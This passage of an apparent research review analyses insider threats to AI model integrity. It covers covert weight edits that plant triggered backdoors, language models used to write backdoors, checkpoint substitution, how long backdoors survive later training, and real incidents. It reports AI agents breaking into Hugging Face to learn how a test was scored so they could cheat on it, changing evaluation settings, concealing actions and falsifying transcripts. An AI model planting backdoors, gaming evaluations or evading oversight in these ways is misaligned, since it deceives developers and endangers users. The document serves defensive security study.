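Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe the Microsoft experiment on agents in full. Their attacker, such as a company insider with write access, can change the weights before deployment but does not control the system prompt, the agent software or the machine it runs on. The edited neurons are almost inactive on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, each one contributes a token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. An AI coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5,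 came up with the central idea in February 2026. Microsoft shared it with security teams and worked on defences before publishing in November.

The main tests used a harmless command. In the table, leakage is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the command still appeared. The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's next-token probabilities on ordinary inputs moved from the original's. Zero means no change.

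| Model | Neurons edited | Examples | Attack success | Leakage | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

The seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B were among more than 12,000 in one layer. Only seven of the 23 examples contained the trigger. Adding more examples made the edit to this model less disruptive but barely raised the success rate. On Qwen3.6-27B, more examples mainly made the attack work more often. The method also worked on Gemma 4 31B. Zeng and colleagues call the two larger models "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 51.0% and 83.7%.

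Finding no leakage in 2,169 recorded sessions is a strong result, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, or 1,400 sessions per million. A backdoor in a widely used agent might therefore be revealed by accident.

The phrase "without model training" also needs qualifying. The figures in the table come from a version of the attack that calculates new weights and then refines them with a few hundred steps of gradient descent, the basic procedure used in training, applied only to the edited neurons. A version without this refinement had a high success rate in most settings but could disturb ordinary predictions far more. In one Nemotron test, its KL divergence was 2.82, compared with 0.0022 for the refined version. Neither version adds anything to the developer's training data.

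Benchmark scores gave little sign of the edits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents at a command line, the original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 tasks and two edited versions completed 37 each. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original averaged 61.7% and the edited versions averaged 57.5% and 60.4%. Scores on the 2026 AIME hardly changed.

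The success rates come from recorded sessions rather than live agents. Zeng and colleagues gave the model a transcript and checked whether it predicted every token of the command when given the correct tokens before it. Yang and colleagues found that tests of this kind overstate how well edited models perform. The problem should be milder here because a partly correct command didn't count, but a live agent can get into situations that no transcript contains.

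An attacker may also need to know which agent software the victim runs, because different programs expect commands in different formats. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit of Qwen3.6-27B to several formats at once. The edited model predicted the complete command in 26% and 75% of cases for the two programs whose sessions they had recorded for fitting, and in 40% of cases for a third program whose format was not included in the fitting.

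### Language models as editors

People who understood neural networks' internals planned the attacks on image classifiers and GPT-2. In November 2026, several groups tested whether a general-purpose language model could do this work instead. Takehi and colleagues had introduced the idea as weight-space programming, in which a language model reads another network's weights and rewrites them to match a description in ordinary language. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), they reported raising a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights.

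Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, asked five language models to plant backdoors in three small networks: a classifier of handwritten digits, a classifier of photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The language models received the weights and a written description of the backdoor. They had no examples from the task, could not run the network, and got no feedback before submitting their edits. The table gives the attack success rates.

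| Editor | Digit classifier | Photo classifier | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.58% | 1.29% | 0.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.88% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.94% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.45% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.29% | 0.99% |

Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three. It changed six weights in the digit classifier, with no measurable loss of accuracy. In the language model it changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, and accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.8% to 94.5%. Conventional fine-tuning on poisoned data also reached 100% success on the language model, but it altered 99.8% of the weights.

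Some of the other successful edits would have been easy to notice. DeepSeek's edit to the photo classifier cut its accuracy from 92.0% to 69.5% and made it give the attacker's label to 24.4% of ordinary photographs from other classes. Wang and colleagues also had no complete record of attempts, so their results show what the returned models could do, but not how often an editor would succeed if asked again or how often it would refuse.

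This experiment was more restrictive than an insider's situation, since someone who can write to a model's weights can usually run the model as well. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the insider's. They gave DeepSeek Flash, a cheap model set to low reasoning effort, several hundred labelled reviews, a description of the backdoor, and tools to try an edit and see the result. It had no training tools and no advice about where or how to edit. The targets were three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, and the backdoor made them classify positive reviews as negative.

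All 18 sessions succeeded, with an average attack success rate of 99.2%. When Liu and colleagues moved from film reviews to business reviews, or the reverse, the average was 97.6%. A session took 16.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card and cost $1.74. In one session, the editor changed 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

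DeepSeek Flash had failed on the language model in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Feedback probably explains much of the improvement, though the comparison is loose because the targets and tasks differ. In Liu and colleagues' sessions, the editor's first attempts raised errors by 25 to 55 percentage points on inputs that merely resembled the trigger. After an average of 3.8 revisions, the increase was below 4 points. More than a third of the editor's calculations failed outright along the way.

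This looks more like trial and error than insight into what the weights mean. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns more generally that a weight edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. The distinction matters for science, but an attacker can use an edit found by search just as well.

These edits may also depend on the wording of the prompt, which is a more practical weakness. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested four editors on six harmless tasks and found that their edits did not work on differently worded prompts. Liu and colleagues used one fixed prompt, so their backdoors might fail in a product whose prompts are worded differently, although an insider may well know that wording.

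These experiments suggest that an insider no longer needs to be an expert in neural networks. Hong and colleagues had to work out a procedure for each kind of network, and BadEdit takes some knowledge of research on model editing. Liu and colleagues' editor needed a written request, labelled examples and less than two dollars. Editing a frontier model would take more, since it runs on many machines whose use the developer may log, and a commercial language model might refuse to help. The insider would also still need write access, which a language model cannot supply to someone who lacks it. The developer may also have given write access to an AI agent, which would already have much of the skill needed.

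### How far this is from a secret loyalty

Each of these backdoors ties one kind of cue to one fixed response, so they are at the narrow end of both scales in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, breadth of activation and freedom of action. Zeng and colleagues cite other edits that go somewhat further on one scale or the other. Some respond to a concept instead of a fixed phrase, and some make a model comply with harmful requests in general once the trigger appears, but even these do not give the model an aim of its own.

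A secret loyalty requires much more. The model has to recognise when a situation affects its principal, including in situations the attacker never listed, and otherwise behave as usual. The proofs of concept that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions came from training. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest one reason why a handful of examples would not be enough. They trained one version of their 7-billion-weight model only on conversations in which it should be loyal, leaving out the near misses. The loyalty still appeared, but it also showed up in 22% of conversations where the user lacked extreme intentions and 19% of those about the wrong politician, compared with 1.5% and 0% in the version trained with near misses. The loyalty's boundaries came largely from the near misses, and an edit calculated from a dozen or so sentences can include few of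 them. Slocum and colleagues had trouble planting even one consistent false belief with AlphaEdit, which also suggests that a secret loyalty would be hard to write directly into the weights.

Nobody has shown that such edits work on a frontier model. The largest models in these experiments had 27 and 31 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current models, and the language-model editors worked on models with at most 3 billion. The success rate was lower on Qwen3.6-27B than on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, but this is weak evidence that larger models resist better, because the two come from different developers and differ in much besides size.

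A loyalty may still be simple enough to write into weights, because a narrow one fits into a fairly small change. Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow loyalty into a model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a compact change to add to them. The change to each affected matrix had a rank of at most 16, so it was a sum of at most sixteen rank-one edits. Researchers have not found a way to calculate that change without training, but an attacker who can replace a whole checkpoint does not need one.

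## What happens when a checkpoint is replaced between training stages?

In a checkpoint substitution, the attacker trains new weights on any data, rather than calculating them, and puts them where the developer's next training stage or servers will load them. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap attack.

### Whole and partial replacements

The simplest substitution replaces the entire checkpoint. But a large checkpoint is usually split into many files, called shards, which each hold part of the weights. An attacker may replace only some of the shards, and the loading program will combine the replacements with the original shards that remain.

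An attacker can also add an adapter, such as the LoRA that Lamerton and Roger trained. An adapter holds two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, for each weight matrix *W* it affects, and the program uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For the 4,096 × 16,384 matrix described earlier, a rank-16 adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 16,384) = 327,680 numbers, about 0.5% of the matrix's 67 million. The original weight files don't change, so a check that covers only those files would not detect the adapter.

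The attacker can instead merge a weight difference into the checkpoint. If *w* is the legitimate checkpoint and *w′* is the attacker's trained copy, the attacker can add all or part of the difference δ = *w′* − *w* to the legitimate weights. The resulting file has the same size and layout as the original. A file that matches no single training run isn't suspicious in itself, since developers such as the Olmo 3 team merge checkpoints themselves. However, averaging weakens the attack, because averaging *w* with one compromised checkpoint *w* + δ gives *w* + δ/2, which may no longer show the hidden behaviour.

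### Accurate records of a different model

If an attacker replaces the final midtraining weights *w* with *w′* before fine-tuning begins, the data logs for both stages remain accurate, but fine-tuning starts from weights that the logged midtraining run did not produce. Chained provenance records, which link each checkpoint to the one before it, are meant to expose this mismatch.

A checkpoint can also be replaced after a developer verifies it but before a training job loads it. Suppose a program confirms at noon that a checkpoint's hash matches the approved value, and a training job opens the file an hour later. The noon check can't detect a replacement made during that hour. Security engineers call this interval a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. With checkpoints, the gap can be long and can recur, because a program reloads a checkpoint after every crash and each server loads its own copy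 of the finished model. The same gap exists between evaluation and deployment if the evaluators tested one copy and the servers load another.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that an independent party verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and that the developer keep checking models in service against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They point out that this is much harder during training, because the weights change with every update and there is no stable hash to compare against. A finished checkpoint waiting for the next stage should not change, so it has a stable hash. Checking that hash prevents substitution only if the program checks the bytes it has actually loaded, or the developer keeps the file where nobody can alter it after the check.

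### What a substitute can carry, and what it costs

A substituted checkpoint can have any behaviour that training can produce, including a narrow secret loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained. No known direct edit can produce such a loyalty.

Substituting a checkpoint takes more resources than editing one directly. The attacker first has to copy the legitimate checkpoint to train a substitute from it, so defences against theft also help against substitution. The attacker then needs machines that can hold both the weights and the data the training algorithm stores, which for a frontier model means a large cluster. Training an adapter takes fewer resources but still requires running the full model. An insider may already have access to such a cluster, while an outsider would have to move a very large file out of the developer's systems and back in.

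Training a backdoor into a model can also noticeably reduce its performance. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) implanted one in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model for programming. The share of tasks it solved in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that any developer who ran the benchmark would have noticed. After the developer's usual training, the backdoored model solved 4.7%.

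But further training can repair this kind of damage. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, a short phase of reinforcement learning restored performance on ordinary tasks and hardly changed the attack success rate. After 22 steps, a backdoored model with 9 billion weights scored 57.8% on Terminal-Bench, excluding attempts that timed out, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. The backdoored model had received extra training that the clean one lacked, so the backdoor may still have lowered its score. Even so, a benchmark score might not reveal the backdoor.

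### When the replacement happens

The earlier an attacker replaces a checkpoint, the more training and testing the hidden behaviour has to survive.

| Time of replacement | Later training | Later testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | Tests at every stage, then final evaluation |
| Before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Tests during that stage, then final evaluation |
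| After final evaluation | None, though compression may follow | Only checks on the deployed model |

An early replacement is harder to detect because the developer's own process produces every later checkpoint, so the deployed model will match the evaluated one. To discover the substitution, the developer would need a trustworthy copy or hash of the earlier checkpoint. A replacement made after final evaluation doesn't have to survive any training, but the deployed file will differ from the one the evaluators approved. Comparing the two would expose the replacement if the developer accounts for legitimate changes such as compression.

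### Why ordinary training may leave a backdoor alone

Later training could in principle remove a backdoor that nobody knows about. Zhan and colleagues explain when this should happen by looking at a single small training step. Let *L*ᵦ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the hidden behaviour, and let *L*꜀ be the loss on the developer's clean data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. Training on clean data moves the weights *w* a small distance η against the gradient of *L*꜀, and to a first approximation

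$$L_b(w - \eta\nabla L_c) \approx L_b(w) - \eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If the gradients are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the step has little effect on the backdoor. Clean data contains no triggers, so the developer's training does not directly penalise behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The formula also implies that some clean training could strengthen a backdoor.

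Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, compared two backdoors that both started at 100% success. They measured the similarity between each backdoor's gradient and the clean task's gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 fell to 70% success after clean fine-tuning, while the one at 0.60 stayed at 100%. This supports the general idea, but under the formula alone, even a similarity of 0.20 should help a backdoor slightly. Cui and colleagues measured the gradients only at the model's last layer, and gradient directions change over the many steps of a full training run.

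### Survival through fine-tuning

Before large chatbots existed, researchers had shown that backdoors could survive fine-tuning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors by altering the weights of language models that other people would then fine-tune. The backdoors still worked after fine-tuning in up to 100% of cases, even when the attacker had neither the user's dataset nor the training settings. They concluded that users need a way to confirm that pre-trained weights are genuine, as they have for other software.

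BadEdit's backdoors also survived further training well. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models with three passes through the whole clean training set for the same task. On GPT-2 XL, the success rate stayed at 100% for the film-review backdoor and 99.9% for the news-topic one. On GPT-J, the rates fell from 100% to 89.3% and 85.1%. After general instruction training, the backdoors for factual questions and opinions succeeded in 82.5% to 99.9% of cases. By contrast, the success rate of a conventionally trained film-review backdoor on GPT-J fell from 95.0% to zero. This was a weak comparison, though, because Li and colleagues had trained that backdoor on only the 15 examples that BadEdit uses.

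Cui and colleagues repeated the test on newer and smaller models. They fine-tuned each on clean film reviews and then on programming and mathematics, with some film reviews mixed in. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Backdoor | At the start | After film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadEdit | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
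| Llama 3.2 1B | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Poisoned training data | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Poisoned training data | 87% | 4% | 2% |

BadEdit was far less successful here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, but most of its effect lasted. Ordinary poisoning often worked better at first, but its effect then almost disappeared. Cui and colleagues also designed an attack to support the clean task's training rather than conflict with it. Its success rate stayed at 99% to 100% through both rounds on all three models. The second round included film reviews to help the model retain an old skill, and these also helped it retain the backdoor. Without them, the success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%.

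### Survival through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to remove even less. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when a trigger appeared. According to Zhan and colleagues, the behaviour remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues add that adversarial training, which looks for bad behaviour and trains against it, may instead have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

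Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors in three programming models through the developer's training, which consisted of 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They tested an ordinary backdoor and one that the attacker had trained further, before release, to make it last. The ordinary backdoor started at 100% on all three models.

| Model | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
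|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. This may be partly because reinforcement learning ran for only 150 steps, whereas the Olmo 3 team spent weeks on this stage. Still, if this pattern holds at larger scale, checkpoints need at least as much protection before reinforcement learning as before fine-tuning, because a model substituted after fine-tuning skips the stage that removes most of the backdoor.

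Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the longest sequence of stages. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents with clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. This attack poisoned the training data, but a model that comes out of poisoned pre-training is in much the same position as one substituted before fine-tuning, so the later results apply to both.

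In the 4-billion-weight model, the more effective of two kinds of trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The other kind's rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a success if the model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts at the same prompt, so these rates are not comparable with the others in this section. A rate of 92.7% on that measure is compatible with a success rate of about 8% on a single attempt. Even a rate that low matters, because a widely used agent gets many attempts.

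The backdoor seldom worked before the clean fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Fine-tuning taught the model that format, which made the backdoor work more often. Testing an early checkpoint for bad behaviour may therefore miss behaviour that appears only after further training.

Survival also depended on how the attackers had written the poisoned text. With another style of document, the more effective trigger ended at 3.2% instead of 92.7%. Model size mattered too, and the same backdoor reached 92.7% in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but have not tested this, and their training sequence had no midtraining stage.

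### When later training does remove the behaviour

In other experiments, ordinary training largely disabled a backdoor. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, implanted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal was enough for a success rate above 90%. Either clean DPO or clean reinforcement learning based on human preferences then brought the rate close to zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights.

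Sanderson and colleagues used a public dataset of human preferences about harmful requests. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same collection in their DPO stage, which had almost no effect on their backdoor. The most likely explanation is that training on these preferences teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor but has little to do with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which runs a particular command. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including when the backdoor was introduced. But if this explanation is right, a developer can't assume that training that removes one backdoor would remove another.

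Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training deactivates their backdoor but does not remove it. In one pipeline, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had little effect, while poisoning both activated the backdoor. This is only indirect evidence that something remains after clean training, because the second poisoning happened during preference training, not after it.

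Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Huang and colleagues tested one method in Qwen3-8B. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this will also remove the original backdoor. Over 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Training the second one away removed almost all the rest, leaving the original with a success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

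This works much better than ordinary training, but it isn't guaranteed to work. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four unknown backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Signs of the original trigger also remained in the model's middle layers after the harmful behaviour had gone. None of these backdoors had been strengthened against later training, unlike those of Zhan and colleagues and Cui and colleagues.

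Most of these experiments concern a fixed response, such as a label or a command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that isn't a memorised string would be as persistent. A secret loyalty might be easier to remove, because it affects more situations and ordinary training is more likely to cover some of them. But it might be harder to remove if the developer doesn't know whom the model serves and so can't write examples that oppose the loyalty.

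## Who could change the weights, and has anything like it happened?

At a large developer, quite a few people and programs can write to the weights as part of their ordinary work, and others could get that access by giving an order or stealing a password.

### Who has the access

To edit weights directly, someone needs permission to read the checkpoint, a machine that can run at least part of the model, and permission to write the changed file back. Checkpoint substitution usually also requires a trained substitute, but it doesn't always require write access to the original. Someone who can save a file where a training job can read it, and can change the job's load path to that file, can substitute a checkpoint without changing the approved one. They could load an edited copy of the approved checkpoint the same way.

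Permissions vary between developers, but the usual roles give roughly these possibilities:

| Who | What a direct edit would take | What a substitution would take |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Read and write permission, and modest computing | Enough computing to train a copy, and either write permission or control of the load path |
| Training job's service account | Control of the job's code or the account's credentials | The same, and a substitute trained elsewhere |
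| Storage administrator | The decryption keys if the files are encrypted, and a machine to run the model | A trained substitute, or an older checkpoint to restore |
| Cloud provider's staff | Access to the stored files and their keys, or to the machines that load them | The same, though restoring an old encrypted copy may not need the keys |
| Executive | Someone with write access who follows the order, or an exception that grants access | The same, and a budget for training |
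| AI agent doing research | Write permission on the account it runs under, and tools for running code | Permission to start large training jobs as well |

Researchers can change the weights most directly. They open, copy and merge checkpoints for legitimate reasons, so another changed file may not look suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to weights and training pipelines, and that their actions attract less attention inside the company than an executive's.

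A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. A training job's account must be able to write checkpoints at any hour without approval, and if an attacker takes it over, the storage log will show the account's name, not the attacker's. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a related weakness. Researchers found a way to impersonate an automated account at Hugging Face that converts models to another file format, which could have let an attacker replace the models of users who trusted that account.

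Storage administrators and cloud staff may know nothing about neural networks, but their job is to move, back up and restore files. If the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the keys, these staff can't make targeted changes because they can't read the weights. They might still be able to restore an older copy, which would be a damaging substitution if it dates from before the model learned to refuse harmful requests.

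An executive without write access may still be the hardest insider to stop. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for what happens when powerful people face little accountability, though none involved altering an AI system. The executive's main difficulty is that someone else has to change the weights and may reveal it. An AI agent that could make the change instead would remove much of that difficulty.

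The account an agent runs under determines what it can write to. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that an AI model with authorised access poses the same kind of risk as a human insider, and that most US insider-risk rules cover only people. Their memo concerns government agencies, but the argument applies equally to a developer's storage. They also count accidental harm, which would include an agent overwriting the wrong checkpoint by mistake.

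Outsiders could also change the weights by recruiting an employee or stealing credentials. Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders as moderately likely. They leave out ordinary cybercriminals because secretly altering a model pays badly compared with ransomware or selling stolen weights. If an employee alters a model and a foreign government is involved, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether it covers someone who subverts a model through legitimate access.

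### Sabotage at ByteDance

The closest known case of an insider interfering with a model in training comes from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model's training, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) places the alleged tampering in June and July, in a research project that had no effect on official products.

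According to an internal notice described in Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, the intern tampered with code because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing. Rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars, figures that ByteDance called exaggerated.

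Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. ByteDance alleged sabotage by the intern, who supposedly changed code to make training go badly. Someone who covertly edits weights, by contrast, wants the model to keep working so that nobody looks for a problem.

One account comes closer to weight tampering. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern put destructive code into models the company shared internally, and that an internal machine-learning team could not find the cause of the problem. Some model files can carry program code alongside the weights, so the intern could have done this without changing any weights. But if Jiemian was right, the intern could write to shared model files, which is the access someone would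 need to edit the weights.

### Unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt

Two incidents in 2025 changed the behavior of Grok, a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Both involved its system prompt.

In February an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had done this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Users noticed the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed the instruction. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working.

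Three months later, somebody bypassed xAI's review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok had been bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided review.

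These cases show that one employee can alter a deployed model's behaviour without approval, and that a review process can fail to prevent it. They involved changes to system prompts rather than weights. A system prompt is ordinary text, so anyone who sees it can read its instructions, and a developer can undo a change by restoring the old wording. Users could not read a backdoor directly from a model's published weights. The May change was also easy to notice because it affected unrelated conversations. xAI acknowledged it the next day.

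### Write access to public models

In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched public pages on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) reports that they found 1,681 valid tokens that developers had left in published code. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could write to an organisation's repositories.

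The organisations included Meta, whose Llama 2 models had millions of downloads, and EleutherAI, whose name the makers of PoisonGPT had imitated. To show that the access worked, the researchers created a repository called "test" in Meta's account. They then warned the owners, many of whom cancelled their tokens the same day.

Lanyado reports no altered model, so this was only an opportunity for tampering. It also involved the copies that developers publish, not the checkpoints they train from, so someone who replaced a published Llama model would have affected the people who downloaded it afterwards but not Meta's own training runs. Still, many companies build products on downloaded models, and their starting checkpoint is the published copy.

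The Information reports that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz uploaded a model containing malicious code to Hugging Face, ran commands on its servers, and gained the ability to read and edit customers' private models. This gave outsiders something like the access of a cloud provider's staff, though they were again researchers demonstrating a flaw.

A real intrusion followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). This is reassuring, but the statement came within days of an attack involving tens of thousands of automated actions.

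### AI agents inside OpenAI

The same agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) adds that agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers.

Changing evaluation settings affects how a test runs or is scored, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The agents also seem to have had a different motive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was outside the scope of their investigation.

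The incident nevertheless bears on the threat from AI insiders. Banerjee and Aarne worried that a misaligned agent might tamper with its successor's training, but thought current models probably lacked the ability. OpenAI's agents have since shown they can get into research systems they were not supposed to reach. Altering a successor's weights in a useful way would take further skills, but language models have already written backdoors into small networks. A developer that relies on evaluations to catch a compromised model also has to protect the evaluations.

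### What the lack of a confirmed case is worth

None of these incidents is a covert weight edit or a checkpoint substitution at a frontier developer, and Banerjee and Aarne name no such case in their account of the threats. Their example of a real attack on a model's integrity is data poisoning. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The best-known insider crime at an AI company is an engineer's theft of trade secrets about AI, reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

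How much the absence of a known case should reassure anyone depends on how likely a case would be to come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that somebody has covertly altered a frontier model's weights. Let *d* be the probability that the public would know about it if they had. If the public knows of no case, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{tampering} \mid \text{no known case}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

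If *p* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and *d* is 90%, the absence of a known case lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If *d* is 10%, the probability falls only to about 9.1%, so the absence of a known case is very weak evidence.

For a careful attack, *d* is probably nearer the low figure. The developer would have to notice the change, and Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits never found a loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the model served. Developers have also missed much more obvious events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Some agents tried to conceal what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), and Wijk and colleagues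 found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated. Human insiders can also hide their actions for decades, as Pistillo and colleagues note of the FBI official Robert Hanssen.

The developer would then have to tell people. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made its public statement in October, after rumours had spread on social media. Hugging Face disclosed its breach within about a week. A company that found a backdoor in its own model before release might see little reason to announce it.

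Banerjee and Aarne expect that crude tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, would cause a sudden jump in the model's error, which developers routinely record at each checkpoint. The absence of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against crude tampering than against a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary performance.

There may also have been few attempts. A thief gets something valuable immediately, but an attacker who plants a hidden loyalty benefits only if the model later has the opportunity and the ability to act on it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might be able to in the near future. If they were right, attackers would have had little reason to try so far.

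## Can tampering be found by examining the model?

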